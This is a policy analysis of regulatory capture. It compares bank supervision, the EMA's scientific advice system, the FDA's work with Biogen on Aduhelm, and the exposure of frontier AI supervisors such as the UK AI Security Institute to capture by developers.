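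There is a reasonable case for the change, which answers the complaint that supervisors lost sight of financial risk at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general has also criticised examiners for taking months to close findings after banks submitted their fixes, according to American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*. But the review of Silicon Valley Bank attributed some of the supervisors' delay there to a higher burden of proof, and the new principles make a demanding standard part of the rules. Supervisors may also have fewer people to meet it, since Bowman planned to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by about 30 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025).

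Guynn and Williams do not mention rotation, cooling-off periods or the review of departing examiners' work papers, so their memo leaves those controls unchanged. But they restrict horizontal reviews, which Dudley had described as a safeguard against capture. They tell teams supervising large banks to stop doing these reviews unless the deputy director of supervision decides that a particular review's benefits outweigh its costs. Without horizontal reviews, it is harder to notice when one team treats its bank more gently than other teams treat theirs.

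Other parts of the memo could make capture easier to detect. Examiners must describe each deficiency specifically enough for a typical bank employee to understand it, and their written report must not differ materially from the criticisms they gave at the final meeting. This would make it harder for a bank to get a finding weakened between the meeting and the report, although it could still do so before the meeting.

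The memo also encourages banks to tell senior officials when examiners depart from the principles. It instructs staff to report unaddressed financial risks up the management chain, but gives examiners no separate route if they think a manager in that chain has softened a finding.

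## Do drug companies that take early regulatory advice get better trials or easier approval?

Drug regulators talk to companies years before a product goes on sale. This is closer to pre-deployment dialogue with AI developers than bank supervision is, because bank examiners mostly judge businesses that are already running. The talks usually lead to a decision on whether to approve the medicine, so researchers can check whether companies that took the regulator's advice did better.

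### How European scientific advice works

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new medicines for the EU, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise them. At any stage of development, a company can ask the agency how to test a medicine so that the results will be convincing. EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* describes the steps. The company sends specific questions with its own proposed answers. Two coordinators from the agency's Scientific Advice Working Party each recruit a team and write a report. The working party may then meet the company, especially if it disagrees with the plan, and it often consults patients. The working party then drafts a reply for the agency's main scientific committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), to adopt.

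A company can ask whether its planned trial will last long enough or compare the medicine with a suitable alternative, but not whether its existing results are good enough for approval. The advice binds neither side, so the company can ignore it and the agency can later change its mind.

When the company applies for approval, the CHMP appoints two lead evaluators, called rapporteurs. Each assembles a team and assesses the data independently, and then the whole committee discusses their reports and votes. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, about a fifth of the working party's members also sat on the CHMP in 2019. The agency's employees who help with advice work in different sections from those who support evaluations, but the scientific experts can do both. Regardless of who does the scientific work, the CHMP approves the advice on how to test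 a medicine and later judges that medicine.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency* (2017), agency staff said they received 500 to 600 requests for advice a year, and developers had received advice on about two-thirds of the medicines that reached an application.

### The agency's study of applications from 2008 to 2012

EMA's own study (Hofer and colleagues, 2015) covered 232 applications. In 143 cases the company had taken relevant advice. For 118 of these, the researchers could check whether the company had followed the advice on three features of its main trials: the primary endpoint (the main result a trial measures, such as survival), the comparator (the treatment or placebo that other patients receive) and the statistical method.

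The agency found 79 of the 118 plans (67 per cent) inadequate when companies first submitted them for advice. Companies corrected 50 of these as advised and did not correct the other 29.

| Applications, 2008–2012 | Number | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company took no advice | 89 | 62 | 70% |
| Company took advice | 143 | 106 | 74% |
| Of these: plan adequate from the start, and company kept to it | 38 | 32 | 84% |
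| Of these: plan inadequate, and company corrected it | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Of these: plan inadequate, and company did not correct it | 29 | 12 | 41% |

"Approved" here means a favourable CHMP outcome. One other company dropped an endpoint that the agency had accepted and still won approval. The researchers could not score the remaining 25 advised applications.

Companies that corrected a poor plan did as well as those whose plan had been adequate from the start. Applications that complied with the advice drew an average of 5.16 major objections, which block approval unless the company resolves them, against 9.58 for the others. The procedure took 367 days for compliant applications and 428 for the others. Companies that asked for advice when their main trials were already under way and then did not follow it won approval in only two cases out of ten.

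These figures are good evidence for following advice, but weaker evidence for asking for it. Companies that never asked won approval in 70 per cent of cases, four points less often than those that did. Chance alone could produce that gap, as the data are compatible with advice lowering the approval rate by about 8 points or raising it by about 16. In 2008 and 2010 the companies without advice did slightly better. The first row of the table comes from subtracting the 143 advised applications from all 232, and their 106 approvals from all 168.

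Seeking advice made little difference to approval, while following it made a large one, because companies that ignored the advice did far worse than companies that never sought it. If the 30 companies that departed from the advice had won approval at the same rate as companies that never sought any, about 21 would have succeeded, but only 13 did. Either these companies had weaker products or fewer resources to begin with, or the CHMP was more likely to reject a trial whose faults it had already pointed out.

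Companies that never asked for advice may also be a poor comparison group. EMA recommends advice particularly for innovative medicines that its guidelines do not cover. If those medicines are harder to get approved, advice may have helped more than the four-point gap suggests. But large companies ask for advice more often than small ones and also win approval more often, which would make advice look more helpful than it is. The table cannot show which effect is bigger.

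### An earlier and less precise estimate

*Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnström, 2017), a presentation to small companies by an official in the agency's advice office, reports a similar analysis of applications decided between 2004 and 2007. Companies that followed advice on the same three features had odds of approval almost 15 times as high as those that did not (odds ratio 14.71). The odds are the chance of getting approval divided by the chance of not getting it.

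The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.95 to 111.16, which is too wide to tell us much about the size of the effect. If companies that ignored advice had a 40 per cent chance of approval, those that followed it would have a 57 per cent chance at the bottom of the interval and a 99 per cent chance at the top. The 2008–2012 figures imply a smaller ratio of about 7.5, with an interval from about 3 to 19. Both intervals lie above 1, so the association in each study is unlikely to be due to chance.

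In the earlier analysis, larger companies had about three times the odds of approval. Compliance was still significantly associated with approval after the researchers allowed for other factors, so company size does not fully explain the link. However, the official figure of 14.71 comes from the simpler analysis of compliance alone.

### Better trials, better companies or a sympathetic committee

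Suppose a company plans to test a heart drug by measuring blood pressure for 12 weeks, and regulatory advisers tell it to count heart attacks over two years instead. The company follows the advice, the drug works, and the CHMP approves it. The advice has led to better evidence and a better decision.

Now suppose the advisers accept the 12-week plan, although blood pressure is a poor guide to whether this drug prevents heart attacks. The company follows the plan and the CHMP approves the drug, partly because the committee has already agreed to use blood pressure as the measure. In the agency's study, both drugs would count as approvals that followed the advice.

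Regnström told companies that the advice reflects the standards of evidence the CHMP will apply to their applications. Following it should therefore raise the chance of approval whether or not those standards are good for patients. In the same presentation, Regnström encouraged companies to seek advice to improve their chances, if they followed it, and to "establish a relationship" with regulators. The second aim would worry anyone concerned about cultural capture, though a small company with no experience of regulators might have innocent reasons to want a relationship.

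The objections that the CHMP raised suggest another explanation, that companies which follow advice are more competent in general.

| Average number of major objections | Followed the advice | Did not follow it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing quality and pre-clinical studies | 1.64 | 4.25 | 2.61 |
| Evidence that the medicine works | 2.66 | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| Evidence on safety in patients | 0.86 | 1.42 | 0.56 |

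The study scored companies only on the design of their clinical trials, yet almost 60 per cent of the gap in objections concerned manufacturing and the laboratory or animal work done before those trials. Choosing a better endpoint would not prevent objections about manufacturing. Some of these companies may also have taken good advice on manufacturing, but experience and money would also explain the pattern. In 2019 EMA told the Ombudsman that 15 per cent of companies that followed its advice failed to win approval, against 25 per cent overall. That comparison does not account for other differences between those companies and the rest.

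### What would separate the explanations

The CHMP itself decides on approval, so researchers need a later or independent measure, such as withdrawals and safety warnings, to test whether it favours companies that took its advice. If the committee is lenient towards those companies, it will approve some of their weak medicines, and their approved medicines should later be withdrawn or given safety warnings more often than others. If advice only improves trials, approved medicines from companies that followed it should do at least as well as the rest.

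Competent companies may make safer medicines whatever the committee does, so this test could miss some leniency. The numbers are also small. If 5 per cent of approved medicines were later withdrawn, we would expect about four withdrawals among the 75 whose companies had followed the advice, and fewer than one among the 13 whose companies had not. A useful study would need many more years of applications. Safety warnings are more frequent, but a medicine may attract more of them simply because more people take it.

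A quicker check is to see how the same companies do with other regulators. If the European agency's advice produces better trials, companies that followed it should also do better with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not give that advice and has no reason to defend it. A researcher would have to leave out medicines on which the two agencies had advised jointly. Decisions by the national bodies that judge whether a health service should pay for a medicine could be another check, if those bodies had not joined in the advice. If companies that followed the advice did better only with the European agency's own committee, the CHMP, it would be much harder to attribute their advantage to better trials.

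None of this would prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since officials may defend their own advice without prompting from the company. To prove it, an investigator would need evidence that a company used the advice to obtain a favour, for example by seeking early agreement to a weak endpoint and then holding the committee to it.

### When the adviser is also the evaluator

In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the advice system on her own initiative. Her staff asked the agency about a "firewall" that would let evaluators look at an application with fresh eyes. The agency said that its own employees were already separate and that no individual expert had the final say on a medicine.

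The agency later reported that in about 10 per cent of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had also been a coordinator who advised the company on the same medicine. In one evaluation each year, both rapporteurs had. Since only about two-thirds of medicines receive advice, the share was probably nearer 15 per cent among medicines that did.

Nearly all the national regulators and industry bodies that answered the Ombudsman's consultation thought the existing safeguards were adequate. They argued that some areas of medicine have few qualified experts, and that excluding any of them could harm public health. They also said that using the same people for advice and evaluation makes the agency's judgements more consistent, which matters to a company that has spent years on a trial. They added that the working party and the CHMP both decide collectively, and that the CHMP's evaluation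 involves many experts who did not work directly on the working party's advice. The national regulators had a stake in the answer, because they supply experts for both jobs.

Many civil society groups and academics disagreed. They argued that experts might feel bound by their earlier advice and fear for their reputations if they reversed it, even after the evidence had changed. Some also wanted the agency to publish companies' questions, which could expose misuse such as requests to be excused from its guidelines. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, accepted in its submission *Shedding light on EMA interactions with companies before a medicine gets approved* (2019) that advice can benefit patients, but asked the agency to measure whether it does. BEUC wanted to know how often companies followed the advice, what happened when they did not, and how many requests concerned matters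 that published guidelines already covered.

O'Reilly accepted that designing a trial and judging its results are different tasks, and that the CHMP sometimes overrules its rapporteurs. But because rapporteurs write the drafts that the committee discusses, their views can shape the whole debate. She thought it natural for people to be reluctant to depart from advice they had given, and concluded that overlap risked bias or at least the appearance of it. Her decision of July 2019 made five suggestions:

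- The agency should separate advisers from evaluators of the same medicine as far as possible.
- When the CHMP chooses rapporteurs, it should take into account whether they coordinated advice on the medicine.
- If it has no alternative to appointing a prominent adviser, the agency should record the reasons and publish them with its public assessment report.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent role in the advice.
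- The agency should attach to the report a detailed log of its contacts with the company before the application, including the experts' names.

The inquiry examined procedures and did not reassess any medicine, so it is evidence that the agency allowed a conflict of roles, but not that the conflict changed a decision.

The agency's own files could provide that evidence. When only one of the two rapporteurs advised the company, both still assess the same application independently, much as state and federal examiners graded the same American banks. If former advisers consistently raised fewer objections to the trial design than their counterparts, the medicine could not explain the difference, because both assessed the same one. Expertise might explain it, because the CHMP picks rapporteurs for their knowledge of the field, and the better-informed rapporteur may see that an apparent flaw does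 not matter. Comparing former advisers with equally specialised rapporteurs who had not advised would help to rule that out.

### What the agency changed

EMA welcomed the Ombudsman's decision and defended early advice, pointing out that a badly designed trial can deprive patients of a good medicine. EMA (2019) replied formally on 21 November. Five days later, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019) announced that the agency would log its advice and publish the log once a medicine was authorised. Experts prominently involved in advising a company would, "to the greatest extent possible", not draft the evaluation report for the same medicine. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *EMA Heeds Ombudsman’s Advice On Avoiding Perception Of Bias In Drug Evaluations* summarised this as ensuring that advisers would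 not evaluate the same drugs, omitting the qualification.

For assessment reports finalised since the start of 2019, the agency has published a summary of the company's questions, the key elements of the advice and whether the company followed it. It releases the full advice on request. In its current description of what it publishes, the agency does not mention the advisers' names or the reasons for any overlap, both of which the Ombudsman had asked for. The 10 per cent figure predates the promise, so it does not show whether overlap has since become rarer.

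On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). The compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) set out in February, legally requires the public assessment report to include the key areas of advice after authorisation, except for commercial secrets. It also forbids appointing a rapporteur who declares an interest that might prejudice, or appear to prejudice, an impartial assessment. But its articles on impartiality and on rapporteurs concern interests such as financial ties to industry, and do not mention earlier advice on the same medicine.

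Some members of the Parliament had wanted to go further. A November 2023 amendment, recorded by Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, cited the Ombudsman's decision and proposed that national staff and experts who give advice on a product should take no part in evaluating it. The amendment would have put this in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding on its own, and the compromise text omits it. Separation therefore still rests on the agency's qualified promise, which matters if governments copy the idea for AI supervision.

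The new transparency rules also limit what researchers can learn. Because the agency publishes advice after a medicine is authorised, the reports show how often successful companies followed it, but not how often companies that followed it failed. To repeat the 2015 study, an outsider would have to request the advice on unsuccessful medicines case by case. Even then, approval rates would show little about what officials and companies said to each other. The best evidence of that comes from investigations of single medicines, such as Aduhelm, the Alzheimer's drug on which the FDA worked with Biogen.

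## What does the FDA's work with Biogen on Aduhelm show?

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two large trials of identical design in 2015, 301 and 302, to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. Biogen stopped both for futility in March 2019 because an interim analysis of about half the patients suggested that neither trial would show a benefit.

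Once the data that arrived after that analysis were included, the high dose in trial 302 beat placebo by 0.39 points on an 18-point dementia scale. In trial 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. To win approval, Biogen had to persuade the FDA that the benefit in 302 was real and that something had kept it from showing in 301.

The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, both then under Democratic control. In an 18-month inquiry, the staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen.

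### From failed trials to approval

In May 2019 Biogen's head of research told Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neurology division, about the new findings at a conference. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, FDA staff listed five possible conclusions, from full approval to finding the drug ineffective. They also proposed that the agency and the company analyse the data together in a working group.

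*Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a set of FDA documents that the House committees published, includes the minutes of the group's first meeting. According to the minutes, a small team from both sides would talk twice a week and brief Dunn and a Biogen vice president weekly. The group was to work with scientific rigour and an open mind, and also to move "as rapidly as possible". Biogen would help keep the record of meetings.

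The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020, though their breakdown of 52 working-group meetings and 66 other contacts adds up to 118. In September 2019 the FDA's statistical reviewer told colleagues that the evidence was not good enough for approval. A month later, FDA staff told Biogen that the data pointed to full approval. Biogen did not apply until July 2020.

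The FDA then asked a committee of outside experts for advice. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing documents for such meetings, but this time they wrote one together. FDA staff showed Biogen drafts of the agency's responses. In October, they asked Biogen to move a paragraph that FDA staff had written to the company's section. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Their dissenting review became the last appendix, starting on page 246. According to *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020), some committee members found it hard to tell the FDA's view from Biogen's.

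On 6 November 2020 the committee voted on whether trial 302 could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. Dunn told the meeting that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate, a marker that stands in for a benefit patients can feel. The committee therefore never voted on whether clearing plaque was enough for approval.

In April 2021 most members of an internal FDA council also found the evidence too weak for full approval, and most recommended another trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate measure while it runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The council did not discuss the idea. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering this route, and it approved Aduhelm on 7 June. Three members of the outside committee resigned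 in protest.

The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed it a month later. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether Aduhelm slows decline.

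### What the records show and what critics inferred

| | Documented | Critical inference | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | No official note of at least 66 calls and email exchanges | Staff avoided scrutiny | FDA guidance did not define which calls were substantive enough to record |
| Statisticians | No invitations to the working group from about October 2019 | Colleagues shut them out because they had doubts | The clinical team thought the remaining analyses lay outside their expertise |
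| Joint briefing document | Staff and company swapped drafts, and the text leaned towards approval | The FDA had lost its objectivity | Neurology staff borrowed a format from cancer reviews and had little time |
| Accelerated approval | The FDA changed course within three weeks of the council's meeting | Officials wanted to approve the drug by any available route | Results from similar drugs had strengthened the case for the surrogate |

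The documents also show that the same people helped Biogen and judged its drug. Dunn oversaw the working group for the FDA. He then led the office that had authority to sign the decision, made a strong case for approval to the outside committee, and recommended accelerated approval. Kevin Krudys, an analyst who attended the working group's first meeting, later presented the clinical case for the drug to the internal council. The European Ombudsman had worried about this kind of overlap between advisers and evaluators.

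However, the FDA's statistical reviewer opposed approval throughout, even though he also belonged to the small team that spoke to Biogen twice a week at the start. It may matter that he reached his negative conclusion within three months, before the FDA had told Biogen anything he would later have had to take back.

The dissent did not reach senior managers in time. Under FDA policy, staff who cannot settle a dispute themselves are supposed to take it up the management chain. Dunn's office said it grasped the extent of the disagreement only about ten days before the briefing document was due, although the statisticians said they had raised their concerns repeatedly. Dunn recalled meeting with the head of the statistics division to discuss the problem, but the division head did not remember the meeting. The agency had promised to decide by December 2020, and reviewers on both sides later said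 this deadline made it very hard to delay the committee meeting.

### The FDA's defence

When the House committees published their findings, the FDA replied that it is "the agency’s job to frequently interact with companies" so that it has enough information to make decisions, as Axios reported in *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). BIO (2025), the biotechnology industry's trade association, similarly argues in a white paper that early contact helps companies submit complete applications and matters most for novel products, where companies are least sure what the FDA expects.

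The agency also pointed to its own internal review. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, had complained of "unprecedented close collaboration" between the FDA and Biogen. In response, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, asked the centre's Office of Medical Policy to investigate. In their report of 30 May 2021, included in *Aduhelm Investigation*, the reviewers found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was justified by the need for a treatment and by the puzzle of two identical trials with opposite results. They found no evidence of inappropriate contacts before the application. They did criticise the use of a joint briefing document when FDA staff disagreed among themselves.

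This review is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. The reviewers interviewed six FDA employees and relied on minutes they knew were incomplete, so they could not have known what people said in the unrecorded contacts. They were also not independent of the decision. At a briefing on 26 April, Cavazzoni and the head of the Office of Medical Policy had both supported accelerated approval. The review appeared five weeks later, eight days before the FDA approved the drug.

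The House committees also questioned its reasoning. The reviewers justified the close collaboration partly by citing Dunn's view that trial 302 might be "a home run". But the FDA agreed to collaborate on 14 June 2019, at a meeting where its staff said they needed more analysis to know whether the results supported approval.

The FDA is right that regulators need contact with companies, since nobody could have made sense of the two trials without Biogen's data and staff. But the agency could have kept notes of its discussions with Biogen, invited its statisticians to them and written its own briefing document.

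### Does the case meet Carpenter's standard?

To show capture, Carpenter and Moss require a refutable account of the public interest, a shift away from that interest towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry's action plausibly caused the shift.

The law provides a standard for the public interest in this case. For accelerated approval, a company must show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA's February 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's disease applied this test and found no sufficiently reliable evidence that amyloid and similar markers would pass. A critic can therefore hold the agency to its own published position. The standard is still loose, because neither Congress nor the FDA has defined how likely "reasonably likely" is.

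The agency clearly moved in Biogen's favour. In June 2021 it accepted plaque reduction as a surrogate, which its guidance had rejected and Dunn had set aside seven months earlier. It is less clear that this harmed the public. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), a memo to the committee's chair, Dunn argued that there was substantial evidence that Aduhelm cleared plaque and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA also relied on trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which reported results after the committee had met. A confirmatory trial later verified that lecanemab benefits patients, and both drugs now have full approval. But Roche's gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed to slow decline in two trials. The surrogate now looks more useful than the FDA's critics expected in 2021, but success with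 other drugs does not show that Aduhelm works.

The first label departed more clearly from the public interest, because it covered patients at later stages of the disease, on whom Biogen had no clinical data. The FDA argued that the drug would bind to amyloid at any stage, and that a narrower label would exclude patients who began treatment early once their disease progressed. Yet it changed the label within a month, after doctors objected.

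The evidence doesn't show that Biogen caused these shifts. The company wanted influence, and an internal document described a "high-touch engagement strategy" with regulators. But FDA staff suggested the formal meeting and the working group. They also proposed the broad label, although some of Biogen's team leaders feared it would damage the company's credibility. Biogen accepted the label and, according to its internal documents, did not plan to object. The working group had favoured full approval, which the FDA refused. Senior officials from outside neurology, including the heads of the FDA's cancer and biologics centres, supported accelerated approval. Patients' demands for a treatment also influenced the officials who approved the drug.

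Carpenter and Moss would probably not call the FDA's work with Biogen capture on the present evidence, and it better fits Kwak's looser idea of cultural capture. According to the first minutes, FDA and Biogen staff "should feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward", and regular contact over the following year gave them time to develop a shared outlook. The content of the 66 unrecorded exchanges could strengthen or weaken the case for capture, since an investigator would look there for a request from Biogen and the FDA's reply.

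### Was the case typical?

The inspector general of the health department, which includes the FDA, looked for similar problems elsewhere. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) covers 24 of the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. The investigators chose ten because people they interviewed had called them concerning, and drew the other 14 at random. Three approvals raised concerns:

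| Drug | Use | What went wrong | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aduhelm | Alzheimer's disease | Analyses outside the original plan; unresolved objections; missing meeting records | Biogen withdrew it in 2024 |
| Exondys 51 (eteplirsen) | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Analyses outside the original plan; the centre's director overruled the review team | Still on sale; confirmatory trial late |
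| Makena | Preterm birth | Reviewers doubted the evidence through three rounds of review | The FDA withdrew it in 2023 after a failed trial |

Exondys 51 raises a different worry about closeness to a company. One of the arguments the director of the FDA's drug centre made for approval was that the company would otherwise lack the money to keep researching the drug or similar ones. The FDA later approved three more drugs for the same disease on the same surrogate endpoint, and one reviewer who doubted the evidence felt bound by the earlier approvals. With Makena, by contrast, the FDA at first refused approval and demanded more data, which is hard to reconcile with capture.

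All three drugs were among the ten that the investigators picked because of complaints, and none of the 14 picked at random raised concerns. If a fifth of the other approvals had similar problems, the chance of 14 random picks raising no concerns would be only about 4 per cent (0.8^14). If a tenth had them, it would be about 23 per cent. The sample therefore makes widespread failure unlikely, but there could still be many more cases.

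It also reveals little about how often the FDA works this closely with a company, because the investigators could see only the contacts on file. For Aduhelm they found 13 meetings, five of them in the year when the House committees counted more than 40. The files for Exondys 51 and for brigatinib, a lung cancer drug, listed 18 and 15, so Biogen's recorded meetings with the FDA did not look unusual. Across all 24 drugs, about a quarter of the 152 meetings appeared only as passing references, without minutes or a summary. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it remains unknown whether the undocumented meetings were an aberration. The House committees found more meetings because they asked both the FDA and Biogen for lists of their contacts and combined them.

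### What the FDA has changed

The internal review recommended that staff file notes of frequent informal contacts, even if only as a bulleted email. In August 2022 the FDA was still putting this into practice. It later told the HHS inspector general that it had updated its procedures and that no further action was needed. On 18 May 2026 the inspector general closed its recommendation on meeting records as implemented. To find out whether staff follow the new procedures, someone would have to compare a recent FDA file with the company's own records.

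On the same day, HHS OIG closed its other recommendation as unimplemented. Congress had created a council of senior FDA officials in 2022 to keep accelerated approvals consistent. HHS OIG had recommended that the FDA define when the council must advise on an application, for instance when reviewers disagree or an outside committee objects. The FDA refused, partly because this would take up too much of senior officials' time. It also argued that officials who had advised on a drug might be unable to hear the company's appeal if the agency later tried to withdraw approval. The law bars anyone who took part in a proposed withdrawal from deciding such an appeal. No similar rule stopped the officials who had worked with Biogen from recommending Aduhelm's approval.

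The FDA still uses joint briefing documents in cancer medicine, where it first tried them. Most other offices are likely to keep separate ones, according to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*. Richard Pazdur, as head of the FDA's cancer centre, wanted to make the joint version standard for cancer committees. Caleb Alexander, who sat on the Aduhelm committee, called the format risky.

Cancer reviewers also summarise what they have agreed with a company before a formal meeting ends, and companies want other divisions to do the same, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Oncology Divisions Have Been Providing Live Meeting Minutes For Years*. The FDA generally forbids companies to record formal meetings, though it has allowed at least one to do so, as Citeline reported in *US FDA’s No Recording Meetings Rule Already Appears Flexible*. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) began a pilot that lets a company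 ask one group of specialists for a quick clarification after a formal meeting. These measures all concern formal meetings, but most of the contact over Aduhelm took place between such meetings. The pilot may also add to the informal contact that staff have to record.

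## Are AI supervisors more exposed to capture than bank or drug regulators?

Most supervisors of frontier AI developers are more exposed to capture than bank or drug regulators, though so far there is little direct evidence that a developer has captured one. They have no power to withhold approval, whereas the FDA could have refused to approve Aduhelm however friendly its staff had become with Biogen. They also lack several other safeguards that help bank and drug regulators keep their distance from the companies they oversee.

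### How the three fields compare

| Feature | Banks | Medicines | Frontier AI | Effect on the risk in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse or delay | Formal orders; can end deposit insurance | No sale without approval | EU can restrict or withdraw a model; British and American testers cannot | Raises it |
| Number of companies | Thousands in the US | Hundreds of requests for advice a year in Europe | Five with US testing agreements | Raises it |
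| Pay and expert pool | Many possible employers | Few experts in some fields | Small pool; few employers outside the supervised companies | Raises it |
| Measures of safety | Capital, bad loans, failures | Trial results on a chosen endpoint | No agreed measure | Raises it |
| Who runs the tests | Examiners, from the bank's records | The company | Government testers; auditors whom developers hire | Lowers it for government tests, raises it for hired auditors |
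| Speed | A visit every 12 or 18 months | About a year per European application | A few weeks before release | Raises it |
| Secrecy | Secret grades, but public audits of the agencies | Much of the reasoning public after approval | Britain publishes; the US centre has stopped | Raises it, mostly in the US |

A developer gains little by capturing supervisors who cannot stop a release. But supervisors who can see a model only with the developer's permission have a reason to be lenient. In the game between an agency and a company, the threat of losing contact made even patient staff easy to win over. This dependence probably matters more than the supervisors' lack of power, because a developer benefits from it without spending anything on influence.

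The American government has found ways to delay a release without a licensing law. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Washington had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two White House offices, not the government's testers, made the request to OpenAI, so a developer that wants a gentler decision has more reason to court the president's staff.

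Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the American testing centre had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of them withdraws, the centre loses a fifth of the companies it tests. The FDIC supervised about 3,300 institutions, and none could opt out of supervision altogether.

Having few companies also makes leniency harder to measure. Agarwal and colleagues used about 45,000 examinations to measure a gap of 0.095 of a grade between state and federal bank examiners. Suppose two supervisors graded the same AI models, and chance moved each grade by about half a step. To detect a gap of that size four times out of five, a researcher would need about

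2 × (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.095)² ≈ 430 models,

where 2.8 is the usual allowance for chance. Five developers that each released four models a year would take more than 20 years to produce them. Rivalry between developers helps a little, since each will complain if the supervisor favours another. None of them will complain about leniency that they all enjoy.

The bank studies found no general sign that hopes of a later job made regulators lenient, but this may not hold for AI. Bank examiners can look for work at thousands of companies, while many of the best-paid jobs for specialists in frontier models are at the handful of companies under supervision. These specialists are in a position closer to that of the patent examiners who were more generous to their later employers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites an executive at an advocacy group who compared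 AI with the nuclear industry of the 1950s and thought that few credible leaders on AI policy were both free of industry ties and unlikely to seek an industry job after government.

Bank examiners also have less room for judgement than AI testers. Beyhaghi and colleagues could predict most of the variation in bank grades from the accounts and the previous grade, so an unusually lenient grade stands out. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) draws a comparison with American car regulators, who crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set standards from them. AI has no equivalent of the crash test. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary from prompt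 to prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in pointing out what others miss. Curi adds that parts of the existing system grew out of efforts to market new models. Without an agreed measure, a developer can propose one that its model will pass.

AI supervisors have an advantage over drug regulators in testing. The FDA assessed Aduhelm using data from trials that Biogen ran, whereas the UK AI Security Institute runs its own experiments. In April 2026 the institute published a test of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts. A developer cannot improve such a result by presenting the data favourably, though it still decides which version the institute tests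 and for how long.

AI testers have only 30 days before release under the June executive order, although an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The FDA's statistical reviewer needed up to three months to decide that the evidence for Aduhelm was too weak. A tester with 30 days has to rely more on the developer's explanations and has less time to take a disagreement to senior managers. But fast releases might let a supervisor that judged one version too kindly find out within months. Anthropic's testers and customers had an early Mythos by April, Mythos 5 by June and Mythos 5.1 in September.

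Secrecy spares officials some of the embarrassment of being lenient. The Trump administration has refused to hand over key documents about its unpublished AI testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Security may justify withholding some of the details.

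### Why a powerless supervisor can look captured

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the UK institute test it first. The institute therefore had no pre-release findings to publish, but outsiders would have seen the same thing if officials had tested the model and buried the results to please Anthropic.

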